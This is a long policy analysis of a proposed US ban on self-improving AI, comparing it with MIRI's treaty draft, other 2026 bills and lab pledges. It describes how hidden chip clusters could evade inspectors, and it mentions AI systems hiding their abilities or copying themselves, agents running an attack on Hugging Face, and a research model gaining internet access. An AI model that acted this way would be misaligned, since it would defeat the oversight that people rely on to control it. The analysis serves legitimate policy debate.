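MIRI's 2025 proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a new international agency to check compliance. Countries would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, where the agency could monitor it with the methods above. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and labs would have to report runs above 10^22 in advance.

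MIRI's ban on large training runs would go far beyond Khanna's moratorium. Its limit is about a twentieth of the 2 × 10^25 operations that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves about 40% of this. A hidden cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, so leaving clusters that small unmonitored seems fairly safe. But if a country had a million such chips and inspectors failed to find 1% of them, those 10,000 chips could reach the limit in about three days. They would draw only around 14 megawatts, perhaps as much as a large factory, so they would be much harder to notice from space than a giant data center. Chip counts therefore need to be very accurate, or inspectors need other sources of information.

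### Why software is harder to watch

Self-improvement is even harder to detect, because much of it doesn't require a large training run. A lab's agents might write better training code, test it in small experiments and pass on what they learn. To an inspector, the chips running these agents would look much like chips serving customers. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, so a lab of that size could run 200,000 by secretly diverting 1% of its chips from customers. The result might be a few pages of code that anyone could carry across a border on a memory stick.

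Better software would also weaken a fixed limit on training. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, 10^24 operations will accomplish about 40 times as much after two years as they do now. MIRI's draft would let the new agency lower the limit, but inspectors would have to know about the improvements first, and a cheating lab would hide them.

MIRI therefore wants to ban dangerous research as well as large training runs. To enforce this, the agency would interview researchers, place auditors in selected organizations and protect whistleblowers, while governments would use their own intelligence services. These methods can work because secret projects need skilled people, and some of them talk. They would be weakest in China, where researchers would take an enormous risk by reporting the government to foreigners. They would also become less reliable everywhere as labs automated their research,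 because a project run by AI agents has fewer people who could talk.

How well an agreement with China could be verified depends partly on whether computing power limits AI research, which is still unsettled. If useful experiments have to be large, a country can't get far in secret, and inspectors who monitor its chips will catch most attempts at self-improvement. If agents can make up for small experiments with better ideas, inspectors will learn much less from the chips. The two sides could then verify limits on large training runs with reasonable confidence, but each would have to trust the other to observe much of the pause on self-improvement.

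MIRI's draft would allow member countries to respond to dangerous development with measures up to sabotage and military force. That threat might deter a government that expected to be caught, but it makes false alarms much more dangerous. Inspectors inside the labs would make false alarms less likely. Under Khanna's plan, American labs would already have resident auditors, and the United States could offer to admit Chinese inspectors alongside them if China admitted American inspectors to its labs. Congress and the labs would probably resist that as strongly as Beijing would.

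## How does the bill differ from other plans to restrain AI?

Khanna announced his bill while several other groups of lawmakers were writing their own bills and AI companies were making promises. The table compares his bill with nine other plans from the second half of 2026, ordered roughly from strictest to lightest.

| Plan | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Penalties | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
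| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Building superintelligence, or any advanced AI during a pause | New cabinet department | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Unveiled 23 September |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | A model improves itself or changes its own goals or controls; a lab trains or deploys a frontier model | New licensing agency | Criminal penalties for staff | Announced 28 September, no text |
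| California package (Becker, McNerney) | Work on self-improving AI | State emergency services office, outside evaluators | Criminal liability in a related bill | Introduced 7 December |
| Senate safety bill (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | A lab fails to take reasonable precautions, or a model is unsafe | Commerce Department, federal courts | Blocked release | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | A new frontier model; an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department, outside auditors | Up to $10 million per violation per day under the emergency power; criminal if willful | Introduced in July |
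| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Frontier development; a serious and immediate danger | Federal government | Civil penalties | Outline released 19 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | A large model without a kill switch; a serious incident | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying a shutdown order | Introduced 23 July |
| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent catastrophic risk | Federal government, through a court | Blocked model | Leaked 16 October, under revision |
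| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (Whitesides, Harrigan) | A lab agrees to federal testing | Commerce Department's testing center | None listed | Introduced in August |
| Trump's accord with AI companies | The companies' own judgment | The companies | None by law | Announced 29 September |

Only Sanders and Casar's bill is clearly stricter than Khanna's. Most of the others would let labs keep building more capable models, but would give the government more information or a way to step in.

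### Banning a result or a method

Sanders and Casar would ban artificial superintelligence however a lab built it, while Khanna would ban a way of building AI systems. Sanders's office announced the plan on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Their plan would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, Barrett reports.

The summary from Sanders and Casar defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Researchers usually reserve the word for AI far beyond human ability, so the ban would start at a much lower level than its name suggests and would cover most of what people call AGI.

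Unlike Khanna's ban, Sanders and Casar's would cover AGI even if engineers made every important decision in building it. But Khanna's ban would probably apply if a lab left a small, weak model to retrain itself every night without supervision, while theirs would not.

A ban on results targets what people fear, but nobody can test a system's abilities before training it, so a lab might discover only afterwards that it had built something illegal. The department would then supervise the system's destruction, which works only if the lab notices what it has made before the system hides its abilities or copies itself elsewhere. A ban on a method can apply earlier, while models are still weak, but it also forbids some harmless work, and Congress would have to define the method.

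Sanders and Casar would pause all advanced AI development until the new department has set its rules. Khanna's bill might also cause a pause, by accident, because it would require a license to train a frontier model and no agency exists to issue one. If that requirement took effect as soon as the president signed the bill, labs would have to stop training frontier models until the agency opened. Congress could avoid this by phasing in the licenses, for example by letting labs continue under temporary permits.

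The closest match to Khanna's moratorium is in California. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced a bill on 7 December to temporarily pause development of recursive self-improvement. The Focal is a small local site, but KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also describes a temporary moratorium, along with safety standards and plans to shut down unsafe AI in an emergency. Another McNerney measure would have outside evaluators oversee AI development continuously.

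Josh Becker, another Democratic state senator, would slow self-improvement rather than stop it. His Keeping Human Control of AI Act would cap the computing power labs use for self-improvement. Focal News reports that it would apply to the five labs moving fastest, though Becker has not named them. State Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors the bill. In *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, CBS News compares the bill to setting "speed limits".

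Labs would report each month how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers. California's emergency services office could also require them to use a minimum share for reducing risks. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* says the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News instead describes the cap and the waiting period for new models as limits that would apply from the start and change every quarter. If the office had to make findings first, a lab could challenge them in court before any limit took effect.

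The growth model of the self-improvement loop, with the average estimate of 1.40 for λ (the return to research effort), gives a rough idea of what a cap could do. Suppose AI systems do all the research and a cap halves the computing power they run on. At any given level of software, the pace is then

0.5^1.40 ≈ 0.38

of what it would have been. Software that a lab would have reached in 18 months would take about four years. The loop would still run, and if λ is larger than β it would still accelerate. That might satisfy someone who wants time for safety research, but not someone who thinks nobody should start the loop at all.

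### Who has to prove what

Khanna's bill would make a lab wait for a license, which the government would need a reason to grant. The Senate bill, the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft would all let a lab go ahead until the government had a reason to stop it.

The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that after testing, there is still a 30% chance that a new model could escape human control. An agency that requires proof of safety would refuse to license it, but a government that must prove an imminent catastrophe would probably lose in court, and the lab could release the model.

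Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have discussed a "duty of care" for AI labs. Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that a lab would have to show on request that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and that the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test its products. How strict the duty was would depend mostly on how "reasonable" was interpreted. The government could also block the release of some models, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

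It is unclear whether this duty would cover self-improvement. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Cruz described the talks as covering catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. A law limited to those threats might stop a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, but not a lab that lets its AI agents build a successor model overnight.

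On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bipartisan bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the committee would not act before the November election.

The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is more developed. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, explains that the requirements grow with the size of the company. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about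 critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need an outside body to certify that they follow their chosen safety framework. A licensed verifier would judge whether the very largest developers' safety practices were good enough.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment in an emergency. The secretary could therefore intervene during training, as Khanna's agency could, but would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office, the developer could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court.

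The SAFE AI Act has a similar combination of safety frameworks, incident reports and a targeted emergency power. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, are still asking experts to comment on the text, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress, would make it harder for the government to block a model. Officials could do so only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The evaluators who check labs would not need a license. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a global slowdown, but the company's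 draft would give the government little power to impose one.

**An emergency power only helps if officials learn of the emergency in time.** The Hugging Face attack began on 11 July and mostly subsided the next day. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. An official with full power to stop the agents would have had no reason to act until the attack was over. Rules that apply before an incident, such as requiring a closed sandbox, don't depend on anyone noticing it in time.

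The AI Kill Switch Act includes one such rule, which would require labs to have a working shutdown mechanism before anything went wrong. If an incident occurred, the secretary of homeland security could order a response that matched its severity, from slowing a model down to shutting it off completely, according to Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call reports in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* that a cybersecurity agency within the department would decide which models and incidents the law covered.

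That agency would have to decide how to apply the bill's $500 million revenue test to unreleased models. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* reports that, according to Lieu's office, the test counts what a company earns from the systems in question. A model earns nothing before release, so the law might not cover unreleased models if the agency applied the test to each model separately. An unreleased model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and that kind of system prompted much of the concern.

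The fines may also be too small. A company that defied a shutdown order for a year would owe at most

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion.

A lab that earned more from a model than it would pay in fines would have a financial reason to disobey the order. A judge could still enforce it, but the fine alone would not be enough to make the lab comply. The FRONTIER Act would add criminal penalties for willful violations, which are harder for executives to treat as a business expense.

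Officials can already act quickly against an AI model under existing law. In June, the Commerce Department used export rules to restrict foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and the department lifted the restrictions later that month. But export rules are a clumsy way to restrain AI. They target who uses a model, so they would do little about a dangerous one that an American developer was training.

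If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act, it would have to reconcile them. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency process the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, while the Kill Switch Act would give a different department an overlapping power. An agency like the one Khanna proposes would create the same conflict with the FRONTIER Act whenever it refused a license because a model might cause a catastrophe.

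### Measuring first or stopping first

A bill from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would start by measuring how fast AI self-improvement is happening. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing center, to track how well AI systems do AI research on their own. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement in which lab employees asked the government to help develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research.

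There is a good case for measuring what AI labs do before restricting it, because Congress can write a better rule once it has that information. If self-improvement stalls for lack of chips, the country will have spent some money on monitoring but lost no useful AI. Khanna's ban could do much more harm in that case, since it would hold back research that posed little danger.

The case weakens if AI changes faster than Congress can respond. Anthropic's estimate of the share of research its AI completes autonomously rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August. Obernolte and Trahan took about seven weeks to turn their June draft into a narrower bill, and the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* treats that as impressively quick. If lawmakers began negotiating only after the testing center raised an alarm, the figures that prompted it might be badly out of date by the time they voted.

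Monitoring under the Whitesides–Harrigan bill is also voluntary, so a lab with something to hide could refuse it. Congress could make the testing mandatory for the largest developers without banning anything.

Khanna's ban would also require measurement, because his agency could not sensibly approve self-improvement without knowing how much a lab was doing and whether its staff could still follow the work. If the agency had no data when it opened, it would have to collect some while the labs waited. The two bills are therefore more compatible than their opposite approaches suggest. Congress could order the monitoring now, and the results would be useful whether it later chose a ban, a cap or nothing.

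It could also decide in advance what would happen after a bad result. Becker's bill comes closest to this, at least in accounts where its limits depend on findings. Monthly reports would show when progress was speeding up, and the emergency services office could impose limits without waiting for a new law. But an official would still have to choose to act, probably under heavy pressure from the state's most valuable companies.

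### Federal law and the states

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters here because California is considering stricter rules than most of the federal bills contain. State lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills on 7 December, including one that would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

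Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act limits preemption to three functions that the federal government would take over. But Trahan's office says it would still bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI, which would probably block Becker's cap and McNerney's pause. The Senate negotiators have also discussed overriding state laws on certain AI risks. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, though the company said that wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

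The SAFE AI Act would set a federal minimum and let states go further. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for the same thing. They argued that Congress should not replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. In November 2025, Bonta had asked Congress to make any federal AI law "a floor, not a ceiling".

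The main argument for preemption is that fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow. The policy writer Dean W. Ball argues in a draft statute that a patchwork of rules on how developers design, train and test models would discourage innovation and hurt startups in particular. Ball would let states keep their authority over how people use AI, as well as their general laws, such as those on consumer protection, civil rights and crime.

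This argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because only a few companies build them and those companies can afford lawyers. The state laws have also been fairly similar so far. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft closely tracked laws in California and New York and a bill in Illinois, with similar requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. Even where rules differ, a lab can often satisfy all of them by following the strictest. If California capped self-improvement at 10% of a lab's chips and New York at 5%, the lab could stay below 5%. Incompatible rules would be a more serious problem, for example if one state ordered a lab to delete a dangerous model and another ordered it to keep the model as evidence.

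A better argument for preemption is that one state should not decide for the whole country. A strict California cap would slow labs whose products people use in every state, and most of those people have no vote in California. If AI progress is vital to national security, it is odd to let a state emergency office set its pace. But this argument favors a national rule only if Congress makes one, and Bonta says he is "not holding [his] breath".

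California's reach also has limits. A lab could move its research staff to another state and argue that California has no authority over chips in Texas. The Supreme Court was fairly tolerant of state laws that affect business elsewhere in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states. But those rules applied to meat sold in California, while a cap on research would apply to work that might never leave the lab.

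Stan's account of Khanna's summary does not mention state laws. Even if the bill does not explicitly preempt them, they might not survive, because courts sometimes infer that Congress meant to take over a whole subject. They did this with nuclear safety regulation, the model for Khanna's agency. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants, but it upheld California's moratorium on new plants because the state's reasons were economic. A California pause on self-improving AI would have safety as its stated purpose, so courts might find it preempted. Khanna could settle the matter by adding a sentence that allows states to adopt stricter rules.

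Preemption makes the strength of the federal rules much more important. A weak federal law adds a little protection if states can still regulate AI themselves, but if it preempts state laws, it could leave the country with less protection than if Congress had done nothing.

### Law or promise

The day after Khanna's announcement, Trump presented an accord in which leading AI companies agreed to "self-police" their development, according to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026). Many of the executives who gathered in Washington had called for a slowdown.

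AI companies had already promised to restrain themselves. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" if its technology went beyond what it could operate safely, and Meta made a similar commitment. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause scaling or delay new models if AI outpaced its safeguards. Sanders and Casar wrote in September that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to act on these promises.

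That was somewhat unfair to OpenAI even then, and is more so now. In August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

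Those are real improvements, and OpenAI made them sooner than any of the bills could have required. A company can change its systems in days, while Khanna's agency would first need to hire staff and write rules. But the company also decides when a problem is fixed. In early July, OpenAI judged a repair good enough to restart some paused tests, and the attack on Hugging Face came soon after. An outside inspector might have made the same mistake, but would not have been under pressure to restart the tests to meet a product schedule.

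Anthropic has gone further in one respect by slowing down without an incident to prompt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, a voluntary version of the waiting period in Becker's bill.

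*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the delay's length. The group's model had recently underestimated the pace of progress, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Other labs also continue at full speed.

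Pausing one kind of work frees chips for another, as happened when OpenAI restricted work with its most capable model in August. Under a legal ban on self-improvement, labs would probably use many of the freed chips for larger training runs, which is one reason Khanna's licenses might matter more than his moratorium. A law would help mainly by binding every American lab at once.

In its September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that companies' transparency commitments are progress, but objects that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Congress could respond by making companies keep their promises. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by having auditors check whether a large lab follows the safety framework it has chosen. In October, a House Democrat also proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House,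 Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less. If Anthropic faced a fine of $10 million a day for ending a pause early, its lawyers might advise it never to announce one. The letter therefore asks the government to set safety standards, which Khanna's agency would also do. That would remove the incentive to write weak promises, but the agency would have to know what a good standard is, in a field where the labs still know far more than the government does.

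## Who supports and opposes the bill, and could it become law?

By early December 2026, no organization or member of Congress was known to have endorsed the Human Control Over AI Act, and no AI company, trade association or Republican seems to have attacked it by name. The bill has practically no chance of passing before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers after that, but Trump can veto what they pass, so the whole bill is unlikely to become law before he leaves office in 2029, though some of its parts have better prospects.

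### Who has taken a side?

According to Stan, Khanna based the bill on talks with METR, MIRI and Palisade Research. None of the three has publicly backed it, but this is weak evidence of what they think, because they have no text to judge and, as charities, can do only limited lobbying under US tax law.

According to an article on Congressman Lieu's website, the safety groups ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network support the AI Kill Switch Act. These groups were able to read that bill, but it is much narrower than Khanna's and has a Republican cosponsor, so a group could easily support it and oppose his.

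The four labs that Khanna's agency would concentrate on have not responded publicly to his bill, as far as is known. They have little reason to attack a bill that a member of the minority party has not yet introduced. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, recently called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Wanting standards does not necessarily mean wanting to apply for a license, even though their wording resembles the title of Khanna's bill.

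On the right, *Ro Khanna Says You Can't Trust Tech Billionaires* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall three days after Khanna's announcement, set his criticism of the industry's leaders against Trump's accord with AI companies. Its defense of the accord would count against any plan for a federal regulator and is not specific to a ban on self-improving AI.

Other Democrats have focused on their own bills. Around the start of October, Senators Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and Andy Kim tried to force a vote on a bill to create an AI safety board in the Commerce Department. The bill would also make companies share new models with the government before release, according to Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*. Senator Adam Schiff has since proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require a license to release an advanced model. On 4 December, Hashim and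 colleagues listed Schiff's bill, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act as the three "serious" bills on frontier AI. They did not include Khanna's, perhaps because it still had no text.

### The White House

Trump rejects Khanna's main reason for the bill. On 14 September, two weeks before Khanna's announcement, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers lacked a consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

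Trump's tone softened during the fall. In early October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. A month later he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

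Trump's administration is stricter with AI labs than his statements suggest. The task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say Schiff's proposal to require approval before a model's release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Trump may therefore object less to controlling AI labs than to Congress telling him how to do it. An informal system lets the White House decide each case as it likes, but a law would bind the president too and might let others sue.

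Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions that led to the accord and circulated language that ended up in it, according to a Semafor report cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The accord leaves open the possibility of later legislation, so Trump could sign a law without repudiating it.

As a senator, Vice President JD Vance warned that premature AI rules could protect established companies from competition, Franzen notes. That is an argument against Khanna's licenses. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, Vance also wondered whether China would keep developing AI if the United States paused, which is an argument against the moratorium. Both remarks predate last summer's break-ins, so his view may have changed.

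### Republicans in Congress

Some Republicans are worried about self-improving AI in particular. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana raised the subject in a letter in June, and Pat Harrigan cosponsored the bill to monitor it. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, the Republican behind the AI Kill Switch Act, helped start a bipartisan House caucus in November to promote AI safety legislation, according to Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026).

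Republicans have also gone against the AI industry before. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill, although AI companies had wanted relief from state rules.

The Republican proposals would mostly measure AI or let someone switch it off in an emergency. Moran called the kill switch "achievable policy" in a statement from Rep. Lieu's office, and has since argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. A lab can install a kill switch and keep training models at the same speed, whereas Khanna's moratorium is meant to stop a kind of research that speeds up AI development. Republicans who want more information may still eventually support a ban if the monitoring produces alarming results.

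### What do voters want?

Most Americans want AI regulation, but polls haven't shown whether they want this ban. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But even Trump says he doesn't mind "guardrails", and the word could mean anything from a reporting rule to Khanna's whole plan.

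Poll questions that mention a trade-off are more informative. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. In that survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The pollster AP-NORC titled an October 2026 release *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Hashim and colleagues also describe a new poll in which voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

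People who want slower AI development may still oppose Khanna's ban and prefer, for example, a tax on data centers or stricter testing of finished products. In the fall of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 adults a question closer to his plan. Sixty-four percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The first of those answers, like Khanna's moratorium, sets a condition for going ahead. But the question was about superhuman AI itself, while Khanna would ban a method of building it.

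There is no known poll on a ban like Khanna's, and the results of one would probably depend on its wording. Most people would probably say no if a pollster asked, "Should companies be allowed to let AI build more powerful AI without human supervision?", and that answer would support the ban. But many of the same people might also say no if asked, "Should the government stop American companies from using AI to improve AI while China continues?", which would oppose it.

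It is also unclear how many people base their vote on AI. Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says it was rarely the main issue, and NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) attributes the Democrats' win mainly to the cost of living and perceived corruption. Sanders is campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, so he has a reason to interpret the win as a mandate. If the other two accounts are right, a lawmaker who opposes the ban risks little at the next election.

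### Election money

A few wealthy donors care a great deal about AI policy. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light regulation, raised $125 million in 2025 from backers including Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Brockman also gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump. Franzen stresses that this was a personal contribution, not OpenAI's.

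On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These figures cover only part of the election cycle, but they suggest that opponents of strict rules had more money and that supporters of safeguards still had enough to compete in some races.

Anthropic's money does not necessarily mean it supports a bill like Khanna's. The company's draft law would let the government block a model only by going to court, while Khanna's bill could stop Anthropic from using its models to build their successors. A candidate who accepted help from Public First Action could therefore favor safeguards but oppose the ban.

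A super PAC can also influence members of Congress without spending anything in their districts, because those members can see what happened to a colleague who supported strict rules. Hashim and colleagues expect AI election spending in 2028 to far exceed that of the midterms.

### Through the House and Senate

In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee would probably have jurisdiction over the new agency in Khanna's bill, Judiciary over the criminal provisions, and Foreign Affairs over the export controls. Each committee could delay the bill. Khanna is the senior Democrat on the China committee, which can hold hearings but cannot send a bill to the full House.

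The majority party chairs the committees and decides which bills reach the floor, so House Democrats could not schedule a vote themselves. In September, some of them instead urged Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

Khanna has got around this obstacle before. A discharge petition signed by 218 members can force a House vote on a bill that the majority's leaders have ignored. In November 2025, he and the Kentucky Republican Thomas Massie used one to bring up a bill releasing the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein. The House passed it 427 to 1, and Trump signed it after months of opposing it. This is the best precedent for Khanna getting a bill past a hostile president, but that bill did one simple thing that many Republican voters wanted. A discharge petition is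 also too slow to help in this Congress, because a bill must first spend 30 legislative days in committee and by early December less than a month remained.

Most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote in the Senate, according to PolitiFact. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Democrats won seven Senate seats from Republicans in the midterms, raising their total from 47 to 54. The table shows how many Republican senators they need if all Democrats and allied independents vote together.

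| Step in the Senate | Votes needed | Republicans needed until 3 January | Republicans needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill by simple majority | 51 | 4 | 0 |
| End debate | 60 | 13 | 6 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 20 | 13 |

A moderate AI bill could plausibly win six Republicans, but it is implausible that 13 would defy Trump over a moratorium unless something worse than the Hugging Face attack happens first. Democrats might not be united either, since some represent states that Trump won easily.

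The current Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, according to Ballotpedia's *119th United States Congress*. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it under a new number. Khanna therefore loses little by waiting, because a bill introduced in December would expire within weeks.

### What the midterms change

Democrats also won the House, with well over the 218 seats needed for a majority, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Will Hold Majorities in Both Chambers of Congress* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries of New York is set to become Speaker. From January, Democratic committee chairs will decide which AI bills get hearings and votes, and will be able to compel testimony from lab executives.

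Trump has said he would "become Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but also that "at some point we'll probably make deals". Democrats will have some leverage in those deals, because the government needs 12 spending bills a year to keep running. For example, they could refuse to pass one without money for AI testing. A shutdown over a moratorium is much harder to imagine, since voters would feel the effects of a shutdown immediately, while the danger Khanna describes is still hypothetical.

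A Democratic Senate would also partly ease the worry that a president could appoint an administrator who would approve every license, because it could refuse to confirm that person. But the president could try to fill the post with an acting official, and a later Senate might be more willing to confirm such a nominee.

Franzen warns that the election gave Democrats no single mandate on AI. Their leaders will have to choose between a modest bill that Trump might sign and a strict one that he would veto. NPR suggests that the party's plans on living costs may serve mainly as 2028 campaign messages, and the same could happen to a ban on self-improving AI. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards. If other Democrats agree, they will probably start with a bill that already has Republican support, which Khanna's doesn't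 yet have.

### Which parts could pass separately?

The annual defense bill is the most likely way for a small part of Khanna's plan to become law. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach measures that would stall on their own. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of this year's bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In early December lawmakers were considering adding stricter controls on AI chip exports and were seeking Trump's approval to do so, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

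The table lists other routes, with rough judgments of how likely each is to succeed while Trump is president.

| Part of Khanna's plan | Possible route | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Annual defense bill | Good, if Trump agrees |
| Measuring AI's ability to do AI research | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, or a later defense bill | Fairly good |
| Kill switches | AI Kill Switch Act | Fair |
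| Containment standards | An addition to the FRONTIER Act | Fair |
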